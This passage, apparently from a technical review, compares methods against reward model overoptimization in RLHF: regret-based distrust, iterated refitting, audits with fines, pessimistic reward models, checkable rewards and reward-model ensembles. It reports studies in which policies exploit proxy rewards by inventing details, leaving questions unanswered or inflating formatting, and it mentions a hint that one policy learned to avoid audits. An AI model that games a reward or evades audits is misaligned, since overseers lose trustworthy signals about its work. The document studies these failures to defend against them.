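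The criterion is much older than RLHF. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) used it to choose policies when a user had specified the reward only roughly, and traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The criterion guarantees that if a policy's largest regret is 3, no other policy can beat it by more than 3 under any reward in the set.

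But the seller who limits regret orders more than the seller who trusts the forecast, and a larger radius raises the order further. Fiechtner and Blanchet cite a critique that regret-based rules can become more optimistic as uncertainty grows. They reply that how a rule responds to uncertainty should depend on the harm from erring in each direction. In this example, the seller loses less on an unsold paper than on a missed sale. If papers cost more, the same rule can become cautious. A language model's developer therefore can't assume that a larger radius always makes the policy more cautious, and an overrated response may do far more harm than an unsold newspaper.

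### The water-filling solution

Wang and colleagues measure the distance between score vectors by the sum of absolute differences, so δ is a total error that an imagined opponent can distribute over the responses to one prompt. To maximise regret, the opponent spends all of it on raising the reward of a single response i. A rival policy that always writes i gains δ, while the chosen policy gains only δπᵢ because it writes i with probability πᵢ. The largest regret is therefore

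max over i of [rᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ)] − Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ

To minimise the policy's value, the opponent instead lowers the reward of whichever response the policy writes most often. The worst-case value is

Σⱼ πⱼrⱼ − δ · (largest πᵢ)

The first formula checks whether a response has enough probability for its score, so a high-scoring competitor needs more probability than a low-scoring one. The second penalises concentrating probability on any response, however high its score.

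The policy with the smallest worst-case regret has a form that resembles filling a container with water. Find the level t at which the proxy rewards above it exceed it by a total of δ:

Σᵢ max(rᵢ − t, 0) = δ

Every response except the best one gets probability max(rᵢ − t, 0)/δ, and the best response gets the rest. (If the hedge would cost more proxy reward than it saves in regret, the level has to rise. This doesn't happen in the examples below.)

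If three responses have proxy rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the level at δ = 1 is 1.25, because the first two rewards exceed it by 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. The three responses then get probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. At δ = 4 the level falls to zero, and the probabilities are 2/4, 1.5/4 and 0.5/4. The worst-case value rule is easier to solve, because its best policy always divides probability evenly among some number of top-scoring responses.

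| Radius δ | Smallest worst-case regret | Best worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.917, 0.083, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 40 | 0.35, 0.338, 0.313 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The radius has no effect under either rule until it exceeds 0.5, the gap between the top two scores. The value rule then jumps to an even split, while the regret rule shifts gradually and keeps the higher-scoring response more likely. At δ = 1, the regret policy's largest regret is 0.375, compared with 0.5 for always writing the top response and 0.75 for the even split. However, the even split has a higher worst-case value than the regret policy, 1.25 compared with 1.125.

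As δ grows without limit, the regret policy also approaches an even split over every possible response. That would be harmless with three sensible candidates, but a language model's possible responses are all strings of tokens up to some length, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The formula doesn't include the reference model, so a large δ doesn't return the policy to its starting point as a large β does.

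### When the regret rule wins, and when it doesn't

Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret rule gives at least as much true reward as the value rule at the same radius. The true reward can be any increasing function of the proxy reward, so the result holds even if the proxy's scores are badly calibrated. The proof shows that the regret rule gives at least as much total probability as the value rule to the top response, the top two, the top three and so on. Moving probability up a correct ranking cannot lower the true reward. In the example at δ = 1, the running totals are 0.75, 1 and 1 for the regret rule and 0.5, 1 and 1 for the value rule.

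The condition is demanding, though. If the proxy ranks every response correctly, the best policy always writes the top response, and the best radius is zero. The theorem therefore compares the losses from two kinds of protection against proxy errors when the developer needs neither. If the true rewards equal the proxy rewards and δ = 1, the regret rule loses 0.125 and the value rule loses 0.25.

The result can reverse when the ranking is wrong. In the first section's example, the proxy ranks the bad response C above A and B. At δ = 3.1, the smallest radius that contains the true rewards, the regret rule produces C 58% of the time, A 26% and B 16%, for an expected true reward of −0.23. The value rule produces each a third of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.2. Both are well below the reference model's 0.796. The regret rule does worse because it keeps more of the proxy's ranking,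 which wrongly puts C first.

Wang and colleagues also compare the value and regret rules for an ambiguity set that allows larger errors on responses the preference data rarely cover. They weight each response's error by how often the response appears in the data and limit the weighted total to ε. The value rule's guarantee then depends on how heavily the best policy relies on poorly covered responses, while the regret rule's depends on how much the best policy and its plausible rivals differ in how often they write those responses. If they all write a poorly covered response equally often, the uncertainty about that response cancels, and the regret guarantee can be tighter.

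The regret rule's guarantee can also be much looser than the value rule's. In the A, B and C example, suppose each response appears in the data as often as the reference model writes it. The weighted error is then 0.056, and setting ε to that value guarantees that the value rule comes within 0.22 of the best policy, which always writes A. If the developer allows 6.2 nats of drift, enough to include a rival that always writes C, the regret rule guarantees only a shortfall of at most 56, which is useless.

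The value rule writes A 99.6% of the time and gets an expected true reward of 0.99, while the regret rule writes C about 52% of the time and gets −0.04. The regret rule writes C so often because the data constrain C's reward so weakly that it could be enormous, in which case a policy that never wrote C would have enormous regret. Optimizing worst-case value therefore discourages responses that the data cover poorly, whereas optimizing worst-case regret can encourage them. Avoiding such responses is usually safer for a policy that will keep exploiting a frozen reward model.

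### Deriving the radius from drift

The rule for the radius rests on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also uses it in an RLHF setting. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[exp(f)]

It follows from the same rearrangement that gave the best policy under a KL penalty.

Now let P be the policy, Q the reference model, and f the absolute error of the proxy reward, e(y), divided by a positive number c. Multiplying through by c gives

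average error under π ≤ c · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + c · log E_ref[exp(e/c)]

The last term involves only the reference model, so training doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and arrive at the rule

δ = δ₀ + c · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The developer can estimate the KL divergence from the policy's own samples, but the constant is unknown because it involves the true reward. The constant also depends strongly on c, as the A, B and C example shows. At β = 0.2, the policy in that example has drifted 1.55 nats and its average error is 0.99.

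| c | Constant term | Resulting limit on average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 2.38 | 2.53 |

If a developer lowers c from 1 to 0.1 to make the radius grow more slowly, they have to raise the base radius δ₀ more than twentyfold for the inequality to still guarantee anything. The rule has δ₀ and c as separate settings, so most combinations carry no guarantee. If the errors have heavy enough tails, the constant can be infinite for every c.

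Wang and colleagues propose setting δ₀ with a pilot run, in which the developer samples a modest number of responses from the initial policy, scores them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and uses the difference as a first estimate of the radius. In the example, the average error on the reference model's responses is 0.056, which is below the constant term at every c. The exponential gives rare, large errors far more weight than an average does, and a small pilot would probably miss C. The two models' scores also need a common scale, or a constant offset between them will count as error.

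Another gap is that the inequality limits the average error on the responses the policy writes, while the ball limits the total error over all possible responses. In the example, that total stays at 3.1 however far the policy drifts, because the reward model is frozen. Drift changes only how often the policy writes the misjudged responses. The algorithm works with small groups of responses sampled from the current policy. A growing radius makes more sense there, because a group's total error does rise as the policy moves towards overrated text.

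### From the formula to a training signal

A developer can't list every possible response, so Wang and colleagues convert the regret formula into a bonus on sampled responses. Improving the worst-case regret means raising the probability of whichever response has the highest rᵢ − δπᵢ, a high proxy reward relative to its current probability. A "hard" version of the algorithm finds that response among the samples and adds δ to its reward. The "soft" version spreads the bonus, since the true maximum may be a response that nobody sampled:

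1. Sample a group of G responses to a prompt and score them with the proxy.
2. Measure the drift and set δ.
3. Divide each response's probability by the group's total, giving a share pₖ.
4. Compute aₖ = exp((rₖ − δpₖ)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how widely the bonus spreads.
5. Add a bonus of δ · G · aₖ / Σⱼ(aⱼ/pⱼ) to each proxy reward.
6. Normalise the new rewards within the group and update the policy as in ordinary GRPO.

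The δ in these steps is a rescaled radius, roughly the total error on G sampled responses instead of all possible ones. In the main experiments, G was 16 and the standard fixed radius was 40, or 2.5 points per response. The extra computation is negligible because the sampler has already produced the probabilities.

The correction never lowers a score. If all the responses in a group are equally likely, the highest-scoring one gets the largest bonus, so an overrated response benefits most. Hedging comes only from differences in probability, which reduce the bonus for responses the policy already favours. The correction is nearly the opposite of an uncertainty penalty, which cuts the reward of suspect responses.

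The scale of the bonus matters too. In the hard version, a bonus of 40 is far larger than the differences of a few points between proxy rewards. After normalisation, one response gets an advantage of about 3.9 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, whatever their scores, which discards most of the information in the group.

The soft version has the opposite problem. Suppose 16 responses have equal scores, δ is 40 and τ is 2. If the responses are equally likely, each gets a bonus of 2.5. If one is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than the others, every bonus falls below 0.002. Responses of 100 tokens can easily differ in probability by that much. Unless the code rescales the probabilities further, many groups would receive almost no correction, and training on them would be close to ordinary GRPO.

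Drift also has a different role here than in a KL penalty. The policy update treats δ as fixed, so the policy gains nothing by staying close to the reference model. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, arguing that a KL penalty still optimises the wrong reward and only limits how far the policy can pursue it. But Brekelmans and colleagues proved that a KL penalty also amounts to a set of altered rewards, with the largest cuts allowed for responses that the reference model rarely writes. A larger δ in the regret method does not favour responses that the reference model often writes.

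### What the benchmark found

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The gold reward model is a DeBERTa-v3-large network that another developer had trained on human preferences. For the proxy, they fine-tuned a smaller network of about 184 million parameters on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. On 5,000 held-out pairs, the proxy and the gold model scored the same response higher 85.7% of the time.

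Each run lasted 300 updates, with 16 prompts per update and responses of at most 128 tokens. No method used a KL penalty. Every five updates, Wang and colleagues scored the policy's responses to held-out prompts. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold score over the initial policy, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
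| Regret, soft bonus, radius tied to drift | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

BSPO discourages responses that are unsupported according to its model of the training data, and InfoRM penalises responses based on a compressed representation learned by an auxiliary reward model.

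The best regret method gained 13% more than GRPO at a somewhat lower drift. The table gives each method's peak, so this gain is over GRPO stopped at the right moment, which is a fairer comparison than one at the end of training. The benchmark doesn't include GRPO or PPO with a tuned β, the most common form of distrust. If Gao and colleagues were right that the penalty affects the gold score much as early stopping does, the peaks for GRPO and PPO are reasonable substitutes.

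Worst-case value did worse than no correction, which supports the criticism that it is too cautious. But the gap between its gain of 0.79 and the winning method's 1.43 overstates the effect of switching from value to regret. The two methods also differed in the soft bonus and in the radius rule, since the value method used a fixed radius. The hard regret method is a closer match to the value method, and it gained 1.17, less than either GRPO or PPO, so limiting regret was not enough to beat ordinary training.

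Wang and colleagues compared a fixed radius with one tied to drift for both kinds of bonus, keeping everything else the same. They found that tying the radius to drift improved the curve of gold score against KL, and that the soft bonus with a drift-based radius did best of the four versions. They show these results as curves and describe the benefit qualitatively, so it is hard to tell how much of the overall gain came from the drift rule.

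### How the experiments set the radius

According to the appendix, the reported runs with a changing radius used a simpler rule than the one derived from the inequality. They set δ to a coefficient α times the average measured KL over the last 20 updates, with no base term. The winning result therefore did not use the pilot calibration. The radius starts at zero, so the first updates are ordinary GRPO. With α = 10, it reaches the fixed setting of 40 at a drift of 4 nats.

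If the drift estimate used in training was close to the one in the table, the radius was about 320 when the gold score peaked. Divided among 16 responses, that is 20 points of error each, while the average proxy score had risen by only 2.5. The radius is better understood as a tuned setting that follows a schedule based on KL, because it is too large to be a realistic estimate of the reward model's error.

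Wang and colleagues tried α values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and τ values of 1, 2, 5 and 10, which gave the winning method 20 combinations of settings. The winning α was the largest they tried, so a faster-growing radius might have done better still. For the fixed radius, they searched 10 and 20 and also checked 40, which became the standard. The appendix lists only one setting for each of several rival methods, including a λ of 1.0 for the ensemble penalty. The ensemble also used five small networks of different kinds instead of the fine-tuned proxy, so its score reflects the different reward models as well as the penalty.

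The gold model never contributes directly to a policy update, but it labelled the proxy's fine-tuning pairs, and Wang and colleagues used its validation scores to tune the remaining settings. They then used the same model to identify each method's peak and measure the final result, so the reported lead may partly reflect settings that suit this particular model.

Two more experiments varied proxy quality. Without fine-tuning, the small proxy agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of pairs, and the methods' gold scores diverged more and showed stronger overoptimization. With a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2% of pairs, the methods had similar gold scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the regret method helps most when the proxy is informative but imperfect.

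This pattern makes sense, but the theorem about correct rankings doesn't explain it. The theorem comes closest to applying to the 95.2% proxy, where the methods hardly differed. The clearest gain came with a proxy that ranked one pair in seven differently from the gold model.

All of this evidence comes from one small policy writing short responses, scored only by learned judges. A gain of 0.16 in the gold model's score might reflect an improvement that people would notice, or a habit that the gold model happens to score highly. Testing a larger policy with human raters would distinguish these explanations better than running more seeds.

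### Choosing how fast distrust should grow

Even if error does grow with drift, the rate may differ between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia language models of several sizes with a bonus for varied output in place of the usual KL penalty. Drift grew steadily in the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models without an immediate collapse, while a similar amount of drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model came with severe overoptimization. A coefficient tuned on the first two models would have set too small a radius for the third.

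Part of the difficulty is that KL counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead measures drift inside the reward model. It records the internal features that the reward model computes for the starting model's responses, and how much those features vary. It then penalises a new response according to how far its features are from the average, with more weight on directions in which the original responses varied little. A change of wording that leaves the features the same adds no penalty, however much it increases KL. This distance is a more relevant measure, but the penalty still needs a coefficient, so the developer still has to decide how much distrust each unit of distance should add.

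A single radius per prompt also treats all its responses alike. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calculates a separate radius for each response, based on how easily an error in the reward model could reverse the training signal. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features h. A response's advantage A over the group average is then the weights multiplied by h − h̄, where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. No change in the weights smaller than

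|A| / ‖h − h̄‖

can turn a positive advantage negative or the reverse. Two responses may both have an advantage of 0.5, but if their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the average, their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. The second response's advantage is much less secure, although a rule based on KL would give both the same treatment. This calculation identifies which training signals are fragile, but a developer still has to decide how large an error in the weights is plausible.

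The level of distrust can also depend on the proxy reward itself. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) applies a weak KL penalty to an image generator's low-scoring samples and a strong one to its high-scoring samples. The model can then correct bad images quickly, while the stronger penalty limits changes on the samples most likely to exploit the reward model. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' bonus favours high-scoring samples that the policy rarely produces.

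In some settings the error may not grow. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge whose scores were calibrated probabilities that an answer was correct, and compared every score with the answer key. Over 100 steps and 25,600 samples, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy while the policy changed. A radius proportional to KL would have kept growing throughout those steps, even though the measured gap stayed flat. However, the questions had checkable answers, and longer training might expose a weakness that 100 steps did not.

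## Improving or refreshing the reward instead of tuning distrust

Every setting described so far is meant to limit the harm from the reward model's mistakes but leaves the mistakes in place. Some researchers think the effort should go into improving the reward instead. In the three-response example, the best β gives an expected true reward of 0.825. If the developer corrects the score of the bad response C from 2.0 to −1.0, the expected true reward at β = 0.2 rises from 0.297 to 0.927, and with no penalty the policy always writes the best response.

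Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that policies learned bad habits despite a penalty. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models from the same two families, with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.005, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the penalty. But by the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score.

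The policies had also learned habits specific to their reward model. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, the two policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented details 97% and 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained on the Llama proxy invented details much less often, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

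Better reward models reduced the problem without changing drift. Under best-of-n with n = 64, the unmatched share of the proxy gain averaged 42% with 5,000 training comparisons, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Wang, Liu and Blanchet's benchmark is consistent with this, since the methods they compared hardly differed once the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95% of pairs.

### Refitting on the current policy's responses

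An overoptimized policy writes the responses that its reward model overrates, so sampling from the policy helps find the reward model's errors. In the three-response example, 44% of pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.2 compare C with another response, but only 0.4% of pairs from the reference model do. A developer can collect new preferences on the policy's responses, refit the reward model, and train the policy again, a procedure called iterated RLHF.

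Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose between them. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on those choices, then trained the policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO with β = 0.0001. Nearly all versions of the experiment used eight random seeds.

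In the most reliable version, each round raised the curve of gold score against KL, but by less each time, and in most versions the improvements levelled off after the third round. The benefit was clearest beyond a KL of about 200 nats, where the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero while policies trained from the reference model on refitted rewards stayed above it. Every version still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

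The best reward models learned from the comparisons of all rounds, so by the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first. Reward models that used only the newest 1,000 comparisons did somewhat worse but still prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same. Wolf and colleagues did not test a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the reference model's responses, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from extra data alone.

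Results also depended on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the reference model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied, which leaves later training little to select from. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights improved results steadily, but the worst runs did not recover. A better reward model therefore can't be relied on to undo the damage from training on an earlier one.

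### Trusted checks during training

A developer can also mix trusted scores into the reward during a single run. Wang, Du and colleagues tested this on a Qwen policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Let e be a response's excess, meaning its proxy score minus its gold score on a common scale. They audited each response with probability p. An unaudited response earned its proxy score, and an audited one earned its gold score minus a fine of

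F · max(e − τ, 0)

They chose the tolerance τ so that 10% of the starting model's responses exceeded it. For a response above the tolerance, the average reward works out to

gold score + (1 − p − pF) · e + pFτ

Without audits, the policy earns the whole excess. At pF = 1, a larger excess slightly lowers the average reward instead of raising it.

The main experiments kept pF at 1 and varied p. Suppose a response has a proxy score of 3 and a gold score of 1, and τ is 0.5. With p = 0.02 and F = 50, its average reward is 1.46, and with p = 0.2 and F = 5 it is 1.10. The averages are similar, but if the response is audited, it earns −74 with F = 50 and −6.5 with F = 5.

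Two language models from a third family compared each final policy's answers to 300 prompts with the starting model's answers. The last column of the table gives the share of the proxy gain that had no matching gold gain.

| Audits | Share audited | F | Win rate | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
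| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Gold score but no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

Each tenfold increase in the audit rate p added 3.9 percentage points to the win rate, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5. Most of that gain came between 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits and added another half point. Rare audits probably do badly because they make the training signal erratic. The algorithm compares eight responses to each prompt, and at a 2% audit rate about 85% of these groups contain no audited response. The policy trains on the unmodified proxy in those groups, while a few very large fines dominate the signal in the others.

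At a rate of 5%, replacing the proxy score with the gold score raised the win rate by 1.4 points without fines and by 4.3 points with them, so most of the benefit came from the fines.

The targeted version audited a response when the Qwen proxy scored it well above a Llama proxy. It had the highest win rate of any method except using the gold score everywhere, but the two proxies disagreed more as the policy drifted, and the audit rate rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%. Per thousand audits, it gained about as much as random audits at 5%. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, but the difference from random auditing was not statistically clear.

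The experiments don't show that auditing is the best use of trusted scores. A run with 5% audits used about 15,000 trusted scores, while the proxy had learned from only 3,000 comparisons. Those scores were enough to label more than 7,000 further comparisons, which might have improved the policy as much as the audits did.

### A reward model trained to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that a KL penalty is an inefficient kind of pessimism because it rules out good policies merely for being far from the reference model. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model before policy training begins. It looks for the reward model r with the lowest value of

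(average score of best-of-n responses) − (average score of reference responses) + w · (loss on the recorded comparisons)

where r both selects the best-of-n responses and scores them. At each step, PET samples n responses to a prompt, finds the one with the highest score, and lowers that score relative to a reference response. The last term keeps r consistent with the raters' choices.

In the three-response example with n = 64, C appears in about 12% of the 64-response samples, and best-of-n selects it whenever it appears. Few comparisons involve C, so lowering its score barely affects the fit. About half of all comparisons set A against B, so ranking A below B would contradict much of the data. The same process would also lower the score of a rare response that was good, so the method's theoretical guarantee applies only relative to policies that the preference data cover.

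Xu and colleagues trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared their summaries with human ones.

| Reward | With KL penalty: win rate | Drift (nats) | Without penalty: win rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proxy | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training ruined the policy that used the ordinary proxy but not the one that used PET. This is good evidence that high drift need not mean overoptimization, but weaker evidence that PET produces better summaries, since its best win rate was only 0.6 points above that of the ordinary proxy with a penalty of β = 0.05. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred PET's summaries 57.2% of the time. The gain was larger in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the model that labelled the preferences also gave the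 final scores. Xu and colleagues report averages over two seeds of 96.1 for PET and 92.0 for the ordinary method.

### Rewards that can be checked

Some tasks don't need a learned reward. *DAPO* gives a mathematical answer +1 if it matches the known answer and −1 otherwise, and it rewrites questions so that every answer is an integer, which makes the matching reliable. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of 1 or 0 and ordinary PPO with no KL penalty. Training was stable, and the 32-billion-parameter model beat a DeepSeek model built on the same base on three benchmarks, with a tenth as many training steps. In early experiments, more complicated reward functions proved unnecessary and could leave room for exploitation.

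The advantage can disappear when a trained model does the checking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several ways of checking mathematical answers during training, with GPT-4o as the trusted judge. After about 450 updates, the reward from a fine-tuned checking model with 1.5 billion parameters diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. The policy's true accuracy later fell steeply, while the rule-based checker remained reliable.

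*Calibrated Decision Rewards* also uses a learned model as its judge, but the judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. The judge has 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that a solution's final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. Two numbers then adjust this probability. They are fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and stay fixed during training. The labelled answers therefore determine how far to discount the judge's confidence. For example, a raw probability of 80% becomes about 71%.

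The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so a constant underestimate has no effect, and the steady gap between reward and accuracy does not by itself prove that the reward was useful. The judge's ability to pick out good answers matters more. When only one of eight answers was correct, the judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

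The evidence that better calibration improved the policy is weaker. A second judge, built on the same base model and adjusted with the same labels, had about twice the calibration error, but the policy trained on it reached 75.5%. With one run of each, the difference is within the noise.

### The settings that remain

The main objection to this approach is that each repair still requires deciding how much to trust the reward. In iterated RLHF, the developer must choose how far the policy may drift before the reward model is refit. Waiting too long lets the policy exploit the old reward, while refitting very often uses up preference comparisons.

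β can also affect whether repeated refitting settles down. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which the process converges to a reward model that further refitting wouldn't change, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. They point out that PPO generally doesn't meet this condition. In the ideal KL-penalised solution, raising one response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 1.1 at β = 1 and by exp(1,000) at the β of 0.0001 that they used. A developer who relies on refitting may therefore want a larger β.

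With audits, the product pF determines how much of the unearned reward the policy keeps. Wang, Du and colleagues tested values of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 in short pilot runs. These closed 17%, 20% and 44%, respectively, of the gap in average excess between training without audits and training on the gold score alone. They chose 1.0, the largest value tested, so a larger one might have worked better. They also left the KL penalty on throughout.

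PET's settings are n and the weight w, where a smaller w means more pessimism. Its theorem gives a formula for w, but the experiments set w to 10, the inverse of the 0.1 KL coefficient used in earlier work on DPO, and the theory doesn't connect w to that coefficient.

Methods that train on checkable rewards still restrain the policy. *DAPO* limits each update, so that once a token's probability has risen from 1% to 1.28%, the objective doesn't reward raising it further until the policy writes new samples. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) penalizes departure from the starting model to keep the policy's answers varied, since they can become too alike even when the reward is correct. The GRPO objective in *SpeCal* (2026) still includes the KL term.

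*Calibrated Decision Rewards* keeps β at 0.001, but how well its judge is calibrated depends on the kind of problem. In a separate run on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The paper suggests recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That should help, but someone still has to notice that the problems have changed and decide when to recalibrate.

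A more basic limitation is that most of what people want from a language model can't be checked against a known answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) notes that this kind of training has mostly been limited to domains where a program can check the answer. Even in mathematics, Hu and colleagues had to leave out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule could not score them reliably. Preference training covers qualities such as tone, tact and level of detail, for which there is usually no scoring rule.

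Developers often follow preference training with training on checkable rewards, but the second stage doesn't necessarily remove habits learned in the first. Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of public models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, at successive stages. The share of responses with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat through a final stage with checkable rewards. In their own experiments with the Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for more of the unearned reward than any other habit they could isolate with a simple rule.

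## Whether disagreement between reward models reveals their errors

An uncertainty penalty helps only if the reward models disagree about the responses they misjudge, as we assumed in the three-response example. Real ensembles may not, because their members usually start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons, so a feature that misleads one may mislead them all.

### How well disagreement predicts error

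Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured the link between disagreement and error. They fine-tuned ensembles to compare summaries. Each member started from the same language model but had a different random final layer and trained on a different random half of the data. To know the right answers, they replaced raters with an oracle, a reward model trained on the full dataset, and drew the labels from its predicted probabilities. For each pair of summaries, they compared the variance of the ensemble's predictions with the distance between its average prediction and the oracle's.

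The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for the smallest ensembles, which had three members, and 0.36 for those with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so an ensemble's confidence can match its accuracy overall even when its disagreement is a poor guide to which pairs it gets wrong. Labelling the comparisons on which members disagreed most improved the reward model no faster than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members are too similar because they share a starting model, and suggest pretraining several separate models or using thousands of members.

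Disagreement looks more useful in a test with unrelated models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify the logical relation between the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' majority vote was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where they disagreed at all, compared with 9.1% of those where they were unanimous. Flagging every pair with any disagreement would therefore catch about 90% of the errors, but it would mean flagging 68% of all pairs.

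All the models gave the same wrong answer on only 29 of the test's 1,000 items, but independent models of the same accuracy would almost never do so. These shared errors matter more in RLHF because the test's sentence pairs were fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training writes more of whatever all its reward models overrate.

### Failures that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles under this kind of pressure. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data. This let them build some ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and others whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

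All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimisation selected. With 3-billion-parameter models and 64 candidate summaries, a reward model gave its top-ranked summary an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random candidate. Other models from the same pretraining run gave that summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed an overestimate of 0.25, less than half the 0.53 revealed by changing the pretraining seed.

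The table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data.

| Reward used to choose among 64 summaries | Mean score | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| One reward model | 85.3% | – | – |

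Averaging over reward models helped, and it helped more when the models were pretrained separately. Penalising disagreement gave no further improvement at this size, although it raised the win rate from 72.1% to 73.1% for the smallest separately pretrained models.

PPO drifted much further and caused visible overoptimization. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the smallest reward models, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the larger model's score from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of five separately pretrained ones. The ensemble reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

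Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that all the separately pretrained members rewarded. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data used a list format, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble, and with three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors easier to avoid. Because all the members rewarded these habits, disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. The researchers explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

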